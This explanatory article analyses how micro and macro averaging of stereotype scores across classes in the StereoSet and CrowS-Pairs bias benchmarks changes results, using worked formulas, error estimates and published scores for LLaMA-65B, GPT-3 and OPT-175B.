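# Macro and Micro Averages of Bias Scores Across Protected Classes

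## What is a bias score, and how is it averaged over protected classes?

A bias score measures how often a language model favors a social stereotype on a fixed set of test items. Researchers sort the items into classes such as race, religion, gender and disability, score each class, and usually combine the class scores into one overall score so that readers can compare models quickly. The overall score is commonly either a micro average, which weights every item equally and so gives more weight to classes with more items, or a macro average, which weights every class equally regardless of its number of items.

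Micro and macro averages can disagree about which of two models is less biased. Suppose a benchmark has 900 items on race and 100 on religion, and an unbiased model would prefer the stereotype on 50% of them. Model A prefers it on 55% of the race items and 75% of the religion items. Model B prefers it on 60% of both. The micro average, taken over all 1,000 items, is 57% for A and 60% for B, so A looks less biased. The macro average, which is the plain mean of the two class scores, is 65% for A and 60% for B, so B looks less biased. The rankings differ because the religion items count for a tenth of the micro average but half of the macro average.

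### What StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure

The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) includes StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs among four representative datasets of stereotypes. Both first appeared in 2020, are in English, and rely on stereotypes that crowdworkers in the United States wrote.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) uses 321 target terms, such as "Arab" or "housekeeper". For each term, crowdworkers wrote a context with three possible completions. One of the milder items is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the completions "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). Five other workers then labeled the completions, and the dataset kept the 83% of items on which at least three of them agreed.

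Researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the completions, rather than asking it a question. The model "prefers" a completion only in the sense that it assigns that completion a higher probability. With a model that produces text from left to right, such as GPT-2, researchers put each word into the blank and compare the probabilities of the full sentences. With a masked language model such as BERT, which learns by filling gaps in text, they compare the probabilities of the words in the gap. This fill-in-the-blank test is StereoSet's intrasentence task. StereoSet also has an intersentence task, in which a first sentence mentions the group and the model ranks three candidate sentences that might follow it.

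Nadeem and colleagues draw two percentages from these comparisons. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value is 50. The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one, and its ideal value is 100. The second is there because a model that chose at random would get a perfect SS of 50 while knowing nothing about language. A third number, the idealized context association test score (ICAT), puts the two together:

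ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The fraction equals 1 when SS is 50 and falls to 0 as SS approaches 0 or 100, so SS values of 40 and 60 give the same fraction. The random model gets an ICAT of 50. Among the models that Nadeem and colleagues tested, RoBERTa-base had an almost ideal SS of 50.5 but an LMS of only 68.2, which gives an ICAT of 67.5. GPT-2 leaned further toward stereotypes, with an SS of 56.4, but its LMS of 83.6 raised its ICAT to about 73. The formula assumes that bias and language ability are equally important, as Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge, so someone who cares only about bias should look at SS alone.

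*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) keeps the attribute fixed and varies the group it is applied to, the reverse of StereoSet. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences. In a mild example, one sentence describes an important discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other replaces "female" with "male". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence. As with StereoSet, the ideal score is 50.

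To compare the two sentences fairly, Nangia and colleagues had to deal with word frequency. A model may rate a sentence about John above the same sentence about Shaniqua merely because "John" is the commoner name in its training text. They therefore leave the differing words in place and score only the words that the sentences share. They hide one shared word, record the log probability that the model gives to the correct word in that position, restore it, and move on to the next:

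score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words of S)

where the uᵢ are the shared words. Whichever sentence has the higher total is the one the model prefers. In 218 of the 1,508 pairs the sentence about the disadvantaged group contradicts a stereotype, and there the count goes up when the model favors the sentence about the advantaged group.

Researchers still run both tests. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) used them to compare models and noted that StereoSet's classes differ in size. Researchers have often changed the procedure, though, to suit chat models. In the *StereoSet* test from Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, the prompt tells the model to avoid stereotypes, and the model then picks one of the three options from a numbered list. GPT-4 gets an SS of 49.5 on this version. A result so close to 50 may reflect that instruction as much as the associations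 the model learned, so it is not directly comparable with the probability-based scores of 2020. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, replaced the meaningless option with "unknown" and counted that as the right answer, which makes StereoSet more like BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that already had such an option.

### The classes and their sizes

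"Protected class" is a legal term for a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, and the benchmarks use it loosely or not at all. StereoSet's four classes are gender, race, religion and profession, but profession is not a protected class in US law. Nangia and colleagues took their nine classes from a list of protected categories published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and describe them as a narrowed version of that list. However, federal employment law does not protect two of the nine, physical appearance and socioeconomic status, as such.

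The same label can also cover different things in different benchmarks. According to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023), StereoSet's race terms are nationalities and countries, which would mostly fall under nationality in CrowS-Pairs. Its religion terms mix names of religions with holy books, celebrations and groups of people. The two benchmarks' "race" scores therefore measure different things.

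Race and color make up a third of the items in CrowS-Pairs, and the largest class is more than eight times the size of the smallest.

| CrowS-Pairs class | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Race / color | 516 | 34.2% |
| Gender / gender identity | 262 | 17.4% |
| Socioeconomic status / occupation | 172 | 11.4% |
| Nationality | 159 | 10.5% |
| Religion | 105 | 7.0% |
| Age | 87 | 5.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 5.6% |
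| Physical appearance | 63 | 4.2% |
| Disability | 60 | 4.0% |
| Total | 1,508 | 100% |

Across StereoSet's two tasks, Nadeem and colleagues list 7,985 items for race, 6,477 for profession, 2,022 for gender and 1,227 for religion. These counts add up to 17,711, but the paper gives the total as 16,995.

Later papers show that the mistake is in the class rows, not the stated total. StereoSet has a development set with a quarter of the target terms and a test set with the rest. Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, counted the development set class by class, and Chen and colleagues did the same for the test set. Their counts add up to exactly 16,995, the stated total. *Logic Against Bias* (2023) gives the same test-set totals for the two tasks, 6,374 and 6,392.

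| StereoSet class | As printed in 2021 | Development set | Test set | Both sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7,985 | 1,938 | 5,923 | 7,861 | 46.3% |
| Profession | 6,477 | 1,637 | 4,833 | 6,470 | 38.1% |
| Gender | 2,022 | 497 | 1,522 | 2,019 | 11.9% |
| Religion | 1,227 | 157 | 488 | 645 | 3.8% |
| Total | 17,711 (stated: 16,995) | 4,229 | 12,766 | 16,995 | 100% |

Recomputing the counts barely changes those for race, profession and gender, but it cuts the religion count by almost half. For the intrasentence task, the printed religion count is 623 and the recomputed one is 326. The digits are reversed, so a typo is a fair guess for part of the gap. The number of items per target term also suggests that the printed religion count is too high. Race, profession and gender have between 50 and 54 items per term. Religion, with twelve terms, has 54 on the corrected count but would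 have 102 on the printed one.

Those per-term figures also explain why StereoSet's classes differ in size. Every term received about the same number of items, but Nadeem and colleagues had 149 terms for race and 12 for religion. In CrowS-Pairs, the writers largely chose their own subjects. Nangia and colleagues paid them a one-dollar bonus for every four pairs on four different kinds of bias, which they found essential in pilot runs to get examples in all the classes. Neither team set the class sizes to match how common or how harmful each kind of bias is.

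It also helps to check which part of the data a StereoSet average covers. Nadeem and colleagues at first released only the development set, and Inspect Evals runs only the intersentence half of that set by default. That half has 2,123 items, of which 78 concern religion.

### Faults in the items themselves

Some of the items are faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other benchmarks, and found that it is often unclear what an item measures. Some items state no recognizable stereotype, some contrast groups that are not comparable, some change more than the group between the two sentences, and some contain grammatical errors. A few of these faults appear even in the examples that Nangia and colleagues printed from CrowS-Pairs. Their nationality example contrasts people from the Middle East with people from "the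 Canada", and "perfumes" in one sentence becomes "perfume" in the other. Their disability example contrasts mentally ill people with white people, so it does not compare having a disability with not having one. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* reports that many of StereoSet's gender items are not about gender. When Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers check samples of both datasets, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items passed and 62% of StereoSet's, but CrowS-Pairs is their own dataset. They have since accepted the criticism, and warn users that CrowS-Pairs may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models. A faulty item distorts the score of its class, and both the micro and the macro average use that score without correcting it.

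### Micro and macro averages

Let a benchmark have K classes. Write n_c for the number of items in class c and b_c for the model's class score. Then

micro = Σ n_c b_c / Σ n_c

macro = (1/K) Σ b_c

The micro average weights each class by its share of the items, n_c / Σ n_c, while the macro average weights each of the K classes by 1/K. When the class score is a simple percentage, as SS and the CrowS-Pairs score are, the micro average equals the percentage computed over all items.

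The gap between the two has an exact form. If n̄ is the mean class size, then

micro − macro = (1/K) Σ (n_c − n̄)(b_c − macro) / n̄

which is the covariance of class size and class score, divided by the mean class size. The averages agree if all classes are equally large, or if the model is equally biased on all of them, or if size and score happen to be uncorrelated. The micro average is the lower one when the large classes have the lower scores. For Model A in the opening example the formula gives −8, the difference between 57 and 65.

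Nadeem and colleagues calculate StereoSet's overall score by computing SS for each target term and taking the mean over terms, which fits neither definition.

The terms "micro" and "macro" come from text classification, where the classes are the labels a system predicts for documents, such as "sports" or "finance". For each label, one counts the correct, false and missed assignments. A macro average is the mean of a measure, such as precision, computed separately for each label, while a micro average is the same measure computed once from the counts summed over all labels.

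In a bias benchmark, the class is a tag that the benchmark's makers attached to the item. The model does not predict it and usually never sees it. The arithmetic is therefore simpler than for a classifier, where filing a sports story under finance counts as an error against both labels. A stereotyped choice on a religion item affects only the religion score. Averaging bias scores is more like averaging repeated records in medical data, where some patients contribute many measurements and others few. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that pooling all records favors the groups with the most records, while averaging the group results gives each group the same weight. They regard both as useful answers to different questions, and ask that reports with unequal groups state which one they use.

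The terms "macro" and "micro" are less clear for ICAT because it is not a simple percentage. Öztürk and colleagues define macro ICAT as the mean of the classes' ICAT scores. For micro ICAT, they average LMS and SS over the classes first and put the two averages into the formula. If two classes of equal size both have a perfect LMS of 100, but one has an SS of 40 and the other an SS of 60, each has an ICAT of 80, so the macro ICAT is 80. Their average SS is 50, so the micro ICAT is a perfect 100. The two results differ, regardless of class size, because averaging SS first cancels one class's lean against the stereotype with the other's lean toward it.

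Öztürk and colleagues computed both macro and micro ICAT for models in five languages, treating each target term as its own class, and the macro ICAT was lower every time. For the English BERT, the macro ICAT was 68.17 and the micro ICAT was 69.42. They also noticed that Nadeem and colleagues had reversed the names "macro" and "micro". When contacted, Nadeem and colleagues agreed that the names should be switched.

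## Why can a small class dominate a macro average?

A macro average gives a class of 50 items the same weight as a class of 500. The small class therefore has a large weight for its size, each of its items affects the result more than an item in the large class does, and it usually contributes more random error. "Dominate" may refer to any of these three effects.

The table below describes an invented benchmark of 1,000 items. Its last two columns show how many percentage points each average changes when ten answers in the class switch from the anti-stereotype to the stereotype.

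| Class | Items | Class score | Weight in micro | Weight in macro | Ten answers: micro | Ten answers: macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 500 | 55 | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second largest | 300 | 58 | 30% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Third largest | 150 | 60 | 15% | 25% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Smallest | 50 | 80 | 5% | 25% | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The micro average is 57.9 and the macro average is 63.25. Three of the four class scores are 60 or lower, so the macro average exceeds 60 only because of the class with 50 items. Removing that class would lower the macro average by 5.6 points and the micro average by 1.2.

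### The influence of one item

If one answer in class c changes, the class score changes by 1/n_c, where n_c is the class size. Each average then multiplies that change by the weight of the class. With N items and K classes in total:

influence in the micro average = (n_c / N) × (1 / n_c) = 1 / N

influence in the macro average = (1 / K) × (1 / n_c) = 1 / (K n_c)

In the micro average, class size cancels, so every item has the same influence. In the macro average, an item has more influence the smaller its class is, and it counts for more than it does in the micro average whenever its class is smaller than the mean class size, N/K.

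CrowS-Pairs has 516 pairs on race and 60 on disability, so one disability pair counts as much in a macro average as 8.6 race pairs. In StereoSet, one religion item counts as much as 12 race items by the corrected counts, or 6.5 by the counts Nadeem and colleagues reported.

A few answers can make a large difference to a small class's score. Nangia and colleagues reported disability scores of 61.7 for BERT, 71.7 for RoBERTa and 81.7 for ALBERT, three masked language models. The disability class has only 60 pairs, so these scores correspond to 37, 43 and 49 stereotyped choices, and each 10-point gap is a difference of six pairs. Changing the choice on six disability pairs moves the macro average over the nine classes by 1.1 points and the micro average by 0.4.

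If two models are one point apart on the CrowS-Pairs macro average, changing six disability answers would reverse their order, but it would take 47 race answers to do the same. On the micro average, it would take 16 answers from any class. A faulty disability pair, such as one that compares mentally ill people with white people, also distorts the macro average 8.6 times as much as an equally faulty race pair.

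A few data points can decide a close ranking even without unequal class weights. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, swapped the models in first and second place. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes to remove, so this is a worst case and weak evidence about ordinary random error.

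### The random error of each average

Random error arises because a benchmark contains only some of the items that its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from an imagined, unlimited pool of similar items. When each item has only two possible outcomes, the standard error of a class score b_c, in percentage points, is

SE(b_c) = √( b_c (100 − b_c) / n_c )

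The square of the standard error is the variance. To get the variance of a weighted average of independent class scores, one multiplies each class's variance by the square of its weight and adds up the results:

Var(micro) = Σ (n_c / N)² × b_c (100 − b_c) / n_c = (1 / N²) Σ n_c b_c (100 − b_c)

Var(macro) = Σ (1 / K)² × b_c (100 − b_c) / n_c = (1 / K²) Σ b_c (100 − b_c) / n_c

A large class adds more variance to the micro average than a small one, because n_c multiplies its variance term. In the macro average, n_c divides that term, so small classes add the most variance. In the invented benchmark, the class with 50 items has 5% of the items and 25% of the macro weight but contributes 52% of the macro variance.

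*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports all nine CrowS-Pairs class scores for LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta. The formulas above and the class sizes give the standard errors and variance shares below. Each class has 11.1% of the macro weight.

| Class | Share of items | LLaMA-65B's score | Standard error | Share of micro variance | Share of macro variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
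| Race / color | 34.2% | 57.0 | 2.2 | 38.9% | 2.9% |
| Gender | 17.4% | 70.6 | 2.8 | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| Socioeconomic status | 11.4% | 71.5 | 3.4 | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Nationality | 10.5% | 64.2 | 3.8 | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Religion | 7.0% | 79.0 | 4.0 | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Age | 5.8% | 70.1 | 4.9 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 5.6% | 81.0 | 4.3 | 4.0% | 11.3% |
| Physical appearance | 4.2% | 77.8 | 5.2 | 3.3% | 17.0% |
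| Disability | 4.0% | 66.7 | 6.1 | 4.1% | 22.9% |

The micro average is 66.7 with a standard error of 1.2, and the macro average is 70.9 with a standard error of 1.4. Disability has 4% of the items but 11% of the macro weight, and it contributes 23% of the macro variance. The four smallest classes together have 19.5% of the items but 44% of the weight, and they contribute 66% of the variance. Race has more than a third of the items but contributes only 3% of the macro variance.

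The variance a class adds also depends on its score, since b_c (100 − b_c) is largest at a score of 50 and shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 100. Sexual orientation has three fewer items than age but adds less variance because its score is farther from 50.

The macro average is still only a little noisier than the micro average, because averaging over nine classes cancels out much of the error in each. The individual class scores are far less certain. The 95% confidence interval for LLaMA-65B's disability score runs from 55 to 79, a range that includes the scores of six of the other eight classes.

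The quickest way to make a macro average more precise is to add items to the smallest classes. If the class scores stayed the same, adding sixty disability pairs would reduce the standard error of LLaMA-65B's macro average from 1.41 to 1.33, while adding sixty race pairs would leave it at 1.41.

StereoSet is more lopsided. If its four classes had equal scores, religion, with 3.8% of the items, would account for 67% of the macro average's variance, and the macro average would have a standard error about 1.6 times that of the micro average. Both standard errors would be below one point at a score of 50, because the dataset has almost 17,000 items.

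Those errors are too small, though, because StereoSet's items are not independent. About 54 items share each target term, and a model that associates "Muslim" with violence in one item will probably do so in others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

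No comparable figure for StereoSet appears in these papers, but an approximation that Baygin and colleagues give for repeated medical measurements shows what could happen:

effective number of items ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

Here N is the number of items, m is the number of items per term, and ρ is the correlation between items that share a term. If ρ were 0.1, the 645 religion items would carry about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the standard error of a religion score near 50 would rise from 2.0 to 4.9 points. The other classes have almost the same number of items per term, so their standard errors would grow by a similar factor and religion would still account for two-thirds of the macro variance.

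The problem is worse in the development set, which has only about three of the religion terms. A model's associations with those few terms get a quarter of the weight in a macro average over the set's four classes.

All these figures describe signed scores, where random error can push a class score up or down. In a magnitude score, random error also inflates the measured bias.

### Where the gap between the two averages comes from

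Random error explains why a macro average is less stable, but the two averages would usually differ even with unlimited items. The gap depends on the covariance of class size and class score. With s_c = n_c / N for a class's share of the items, it is

micro − macro = Σ (s_c − 1/K)(b_c − macro) = K × Cov(s, b)

This follows from subtracting the two definitions. The terms s_c − 1/K add up to zero, so subtracting the macro average from every class score leaves the difference unchanged. Economists use the same identity to study industry productivity. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, trace it to a 1996 paper by Olley and Pakes. An industry's productivity, weighted by market share, equals the unweighted mean over firms plus a covariance term, which is positive when the more productive firms have the larger market shares.

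A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the gap also equals

micro − macro = r × (SD of class sizes / mean class size) × (SD of class scores)

where r is the correlation between size and score. The gap closes if any of the three factors is zero. Since r lies between −1 and 1, the other two factors set an upper limit on the gap. In CrowS-Pairs the standard deviation of the class sizes is 0.82 times their mean, so the averages can never differ by more than 0.82 times the standard deviation of the class scores. For LLaMA-65B that limit is 5.9 points. The correlation is −0.71, which gives the actual gap of −4.2.

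The sum also gives each class's contribution to the gap. In the invented benchmark, the micro average is 5.35 points below the macro average, and the smallest class, with its score of 80, accounts for 3.35 of those points. LLaMA-65B's micro average is also lower, by 4.2 points, but race accounts for 3.2 of them because it is the largest class and has the lowest score. Disability, the smallest class, narrows the gap by 0.3 points because its score is below the macro average.

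Random error in the small classes doesn't explain LLaMA-65B's gap between the two averages either. The same items enter both averages, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. The gap's standard error is 0.9 points, about a fifth of the gap itself.

Either average can be higher. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared the two averages of classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are better when higher. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the micro average was 0.89 and the macro average was 0.84, because the classifier did worse on the rarer types. On Dry Bean, a dataset of bean varieties, the macro average was slightly higher.

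Medical statisticians face the same problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, describe a hypothetical trial in which the treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every cluster does. They call cluster size "informative" when it is associated with the outcome or the treatment effect. The association can have a substantive cause, such as better staffing in large hospitals, or the trial itself can produce it, for example when the clusters that treat patients best are also the best at recruiting them.

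The way crowdworkers wrote CrowS-Pairs could itself have produced an association between class size and bias score. They largely chose their own subjects, and stereotypes that come easily to mind may also be common in the text that models learn from. That would give the large classes higher scores, but LLaMA-65B's scores show the opposite pattern.

### How large classes dominate a micro average

The micro average has the reverse weakness, since large classes can dominate it. Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of text classification* gives an example in which a system is right in 10 of 20 assignments to a small class and 90 of 100 to a large one. The macro-averaged precision is 0.70. The micro-averaged precision is 0.83, close to the large class's 0.90, and the textbook concludes that micro averages really measure performance on the large classes.

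Its results for Reuters news articles show how this affects a comparison of methods. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word frequencies, trailed a support vector machine by 9 points on micro-averaged F1 (80 against 89) and by 13 points on macro-averaged F1 (47 against 60). Naive Bayes did much worse on the small classes, some of which had only about ten training examples, but this had little effect on the micro average.

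Researchers have known about the effect for decades. Lewis (1991) explained in *Evaluating Text Categorization* that people who tested search engines preferred macro averages because a micro average would mainly reflect the users who wanted many documents. Researchers who sorted texts into categories still usually chose the micro average. Lewis also pointed out that macro averages have a practical drawback, because a measure such as precision is undefined for a class if its denominator is zero. This can easily happen in one small class but almost never happens in the pooled data.

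The same thing happens when the classes are groups of people. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. White patients made up 69% of the data and Asian patients 3%. One model, GatorTron, had a precision of 66.4% for White patients, 58.8% for Asian patients and 65.6% overall. The unweighted mean over the five racial and ethnic groups is 62.9%. The overall figure alone gives little sign of the gap of almost eight points between White and Asian patients.

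*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025) uses macro-averaged accuracy, arguing that it is fairer when classes differ in size. Macro averaging gives small classes as much weight as large ones, but it also increases random error. If every item had the same variance, the micro average would have the smallest standard error of any weighted average of the class scores.

In StereoSet, race and profession make up 84% of the items on the corrected counts, or 82% on the printed ones. Suppose a model had an ideal score of 50 on race, profession and gender but preferred the stereotype on 90% of the religion items. Its micro average would be 51.5, which looks almost unbiased, while its macro average would be 60. StereoSet's own average over target terms would also hide the problem, because only 12 of the 321 terms concern religion.

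## Can the choice of average change which model looks less biased?

The choice of average can change which model looks less biased if each model has the lower score in some of the classes. Published tables contain at least two such reversals, one on CrowS-Pairs and one on StereoSet. They involve GPT-3, OPT-175B and LLaMA-65B, models from 2020 to 2023 that newer ones have replaced, so the reversals are useful only as worked examples. The original papers give one overall score per model, so the second average in each comparison below is recalculated from their class scores.

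### LLaMA, GPT-3 and OPT on CrowS-Pairs

Touvron and colleagues compared LLaMA-65B with two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. Their scores for the two larger models match those that Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) published a year earlier in *OPT*. Touvron and colleagues reported averages of 66.6 for LLaMA, 67.2 for GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT, and concluded that LLaMA "compares slightly favorably to both models on average".

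Each class score can be converted into a whole number of sentence pairs. LLaMA's 57.0 on race, for example, is 294 of 516 pairs. Over all nine classes, LLaMA preferred the stereotype on 1,005 of the 1,508 pairs, GPT-3 on 1,013 and OPT on 1,048. Dividing these counts by 1,508 gives the three reported averages, so they are micro averages. The macro averages, which are the unweighted means of the nine class scores, rank the models in a different order.

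| Model | Stereotyped choices | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1,005 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3 | 1,013 | 67.2 | 69.8 |
| OPT-175B | 1,048 | 69.5 | 71.3 |

LLaMA looks less biased than GPT-3 on the micro average and more biased on the macro average. The next table shows the gap between the two models by class. A minus sign means LLaMA had the lower score.

| Class | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3 | Difference in pairs | Contribution to micro gap | Contribution to macro gap |
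|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race / color | 57.0 | 64.7 | −40 | −2.65 | −0.86 |
| Gender | 70.6 | 62.6 | +21 | +1.39 | +0.89 |
| Socioeconomic status | 71.5 | 73.8 | −4 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Nationality | 64.2 | 61.6 | +4 | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| Religion | 79.0 | 73.3 | +6 | +0.40 | +0.63 |
| Age | 70.1 | 64.4 | +5 | +0.33 | +0.64 |
| Sexual orientation | 81.0 | 76.2 | +4 | +0.27 | +0.53 |
| Physical appearance | 77.8 | 74.6 | +2 | +0.13 | +0.35 |
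| Disability | 66.7 | 76.7 | −6 | −0.40 | −1.11 |
| All classes | | | −8 | −0.53 | +1.10 |

LLaMA scores higher than GPT-3 in six of the nine classes, and its micro average is lower only because of the race pairs. It preferred the stereotype on 40 fewer race pairs than GPT-3, but on 32 more pairs across the other eight classes. Without the race pairs, the micro averages would be 71.7 for LLaMA and 68.4 for GPT-3.

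Race contributes only a third as much to the gap in the macro average as in the micro average, while religion, age, sexual orientation and physical appearance contribute more. LLaMA scores ten points lower than GPT-3 on disability, and without that class its macro average would be further above GPT-3's.

The order changes well before the weights become equal. Suppose the weight of each class moves gradually from its share of the items to an equal share:

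weight of class c = (1 − t) × n_c / N + t / K

At t = 0 this gives the micro average, and at t = 1 the macro average. The gap between the models changes linearly from −0.53 to +1.10, so it reaches zero at t = 0.53 / (0.53 + 1.10), about a third of the way. (The rounded class scores give 31%, and the whole numbers of pairs give 33%.) At that point race has 27% of the weight, compared with 34% in the micro average and 11% in the macro.

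LLaMA still looks less biased than OPT under the macro average, but its advantage shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.4. LLaMA scores higher than OPT in the same six classes as before, but its macro average is slightly lower because it scores 11.6 points lower on race and 10 points lower on disability. The number of classes in which a model does better therefore does not determine its macro average either. The claim that LLaMA compares favorably to both models holds for the micro average, but only against OPT for the macro average.

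### GPT-3 and OPT on StereoSet

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and OPT-175B on StereoSet. The table gives each model's language modeling score (LMS), stereotype score (SS) and ICAT, which combines the two. Higher is better for LMS and ICAT, and closer to 50 is better for SS.

| Class | Share of items | LMS: GPT-3 | LMS: OPT | SS: GPT-3 | SS: OPT | ICAT: GPT-3 | ICAT: OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
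| Race | 46.3% | 77.0 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| Profession | 38.1% | 78.4 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| Gender | 11.9% | 75.6 | 74.0 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Religion | 3.8% | 80.8 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| Reported overall | | 77.6 | 74.8 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Plain mean of the classes | | 78.0 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

GPT-3 has the higher overall ICAT as reported, but OPT has the higher plain mean of the four ICATs. OPT also scores higher when macro ICAT is computed by putting the averaged LMS and SS into the formula, which gives 60.6 for OPT and 59.9 for GPT-3.

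GPT-3 has a better ICAT than OPT on race and profession, which together have 84% of the items, but a worse one on gender and religion. As the weights shift from class size toward equal, OPT overtakes GPT-3 about halfway.

However, this reversal reflects language ability more than stereotyping. OPT's SS is lower than GPT-3's in three classes and equal in the fourth, so no weighting of the classes can make GPT-3 look less biased on SS. GPT-3's higher overall ICAT comes from its LMS, which is 4.3 points higher on profession and 2.1 points higher on race. Someone who reads ICAT as a bias score would therefore mistake a change in how much each class's LMS counts for a change in which model is less biased.

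### Are these gaps larger than random error?

Neither reversal involves a large gap. On CrowS-Pairs, LLaMA and GPT-3 differ by 0.5 points in their micro averages and 1.1 points in their macro averages. If the two models' choices were unrelated, these differences would have standard errors of 1.7 and 2.0 points, respectively.

Those standard errors are probably too large, because both models were tested on the same 1,508 pairs and likely preferred the stereotype on many of the same ones. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the models pair by pair, so only the pairs on which they chose differently affect the result. The test requires each model's choice on every pair, which neither paper includes.

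The class scores still put a rough lower limit on the standard error a paired test could give. LLaMA preferred the stereotype on 40 fewer race pairs than GPT-3, so the two must have chosen differently on at least 40 race pairs. Applying the same reasoning to every class gives a total of at least 92 disagreements. The standard error of the micro gap is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the total number of pairs, so it cannot be much smaller than √92 / 1,508, or 0.6 points. The corresponding minimum for the macro gap is 0.7 points.

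The micro gap is therefore less than one standard error, and the macro gap is at most about 1.5 standard errors. Both fall short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require, so neither ranking of the models is established. The true ratios of gap to standard error are almost certainly lower, because the minimum standard error assumes that all the disagreements within each class went in the same direction.

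With a record of every choice, we could still answer the narrower question of whether changing the weights really favors GPT-3 or only appears to in this sample of items. The gap changes by 1.6 points between the two averages, and the standard error of that change is between 0.5 and 1.2 points. The change would be clear if the standard error were near 0.5, but it could be chance if the standard error were near 1.2.

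The comparison is also uncertain because different teams measured the models. Touvron and colleagues ran LLaMA themselves and compared its scores with those Zhang and colleagues had obtained. Small differences in how the two teams prepared the sentences or calculated the probabilities could matter when the micro gap is eight pairs.

The StereoSet gaps are also within random error. If Zhang and colleagues used the development set, the only part available at first, each model's ICAT would have a standard error of about 1.3 points with class-size weights and 2.0 points with equal weights. The gaps between the models are 0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively. Using the whole dataset would halve the standard errors, but they would still be too large to tell the models apart. Zhang and colleagues described the two overall ICATs as very close.

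### When the two averages must agree

The gap between two models' weighted averages is the weighted average of their gaps in each class:

average of A − average of B = Σ w_c (b_A,c − b_B,c)

If A has the lower score in every class, every term in the sum is negative or zero, so A has the lower average under any fixed weighting. The gap between the two averages is at least A's smallest lead in any class and at most its largest.

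*GLM-130B* (2022) compares the StereoSet scores of a model trained on English and Chinese with the same GPT-3 and OPT scores. The model, GLM-130B, has an SS of 59.6 on profession, 63.5 on gender, 53.5 on religion and 54.1 on race, all lower than the scores of the other two models. The gap with OPT ranges from 0.1 points on gender to 5.5 on religion, so GLM-130B's average would be lower than OPT's by an amount in that range under any choice of class weights. GLM-130B also has the higher LMS and ICAT in all four classes, so the way of averaging ICAT doesn't change the ranking either.

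Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific text, also has a lower SS and a higher ICAT than GPT-3 and OPT in every class, according to *Galactica* (2022). In the original CrowS-Pairs results from Nangia and colleagues, BERT likewise scores lower than ALBERT in all nine classes.

Whether GLM-130B or Galactica looks less biased depends on the choice of measure, but not on the choice of average. Galactica has the lower SS in both the reported overall score (56.2 against 57.3) and the plain mean over the classes (56.6 against 57.7). GLM-130B has the higher ICAT in all four classes, so its average ICAT is higher under any weighting.

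The rule about leading in every class requires that both models get the same weights and that a lower score is better in every class. The second condition fails when signed scores lie on both sides of 50. Suppose model A scores 60 in each of two equally large classes, while model B scores 35 in one and 65 in the other. A is closer to 50 in both classes, but its average is 60 and B's is the ideal 50. Averaging the distances from 50 instead would put A ahead, since its average distance is 10 and B's is 15.

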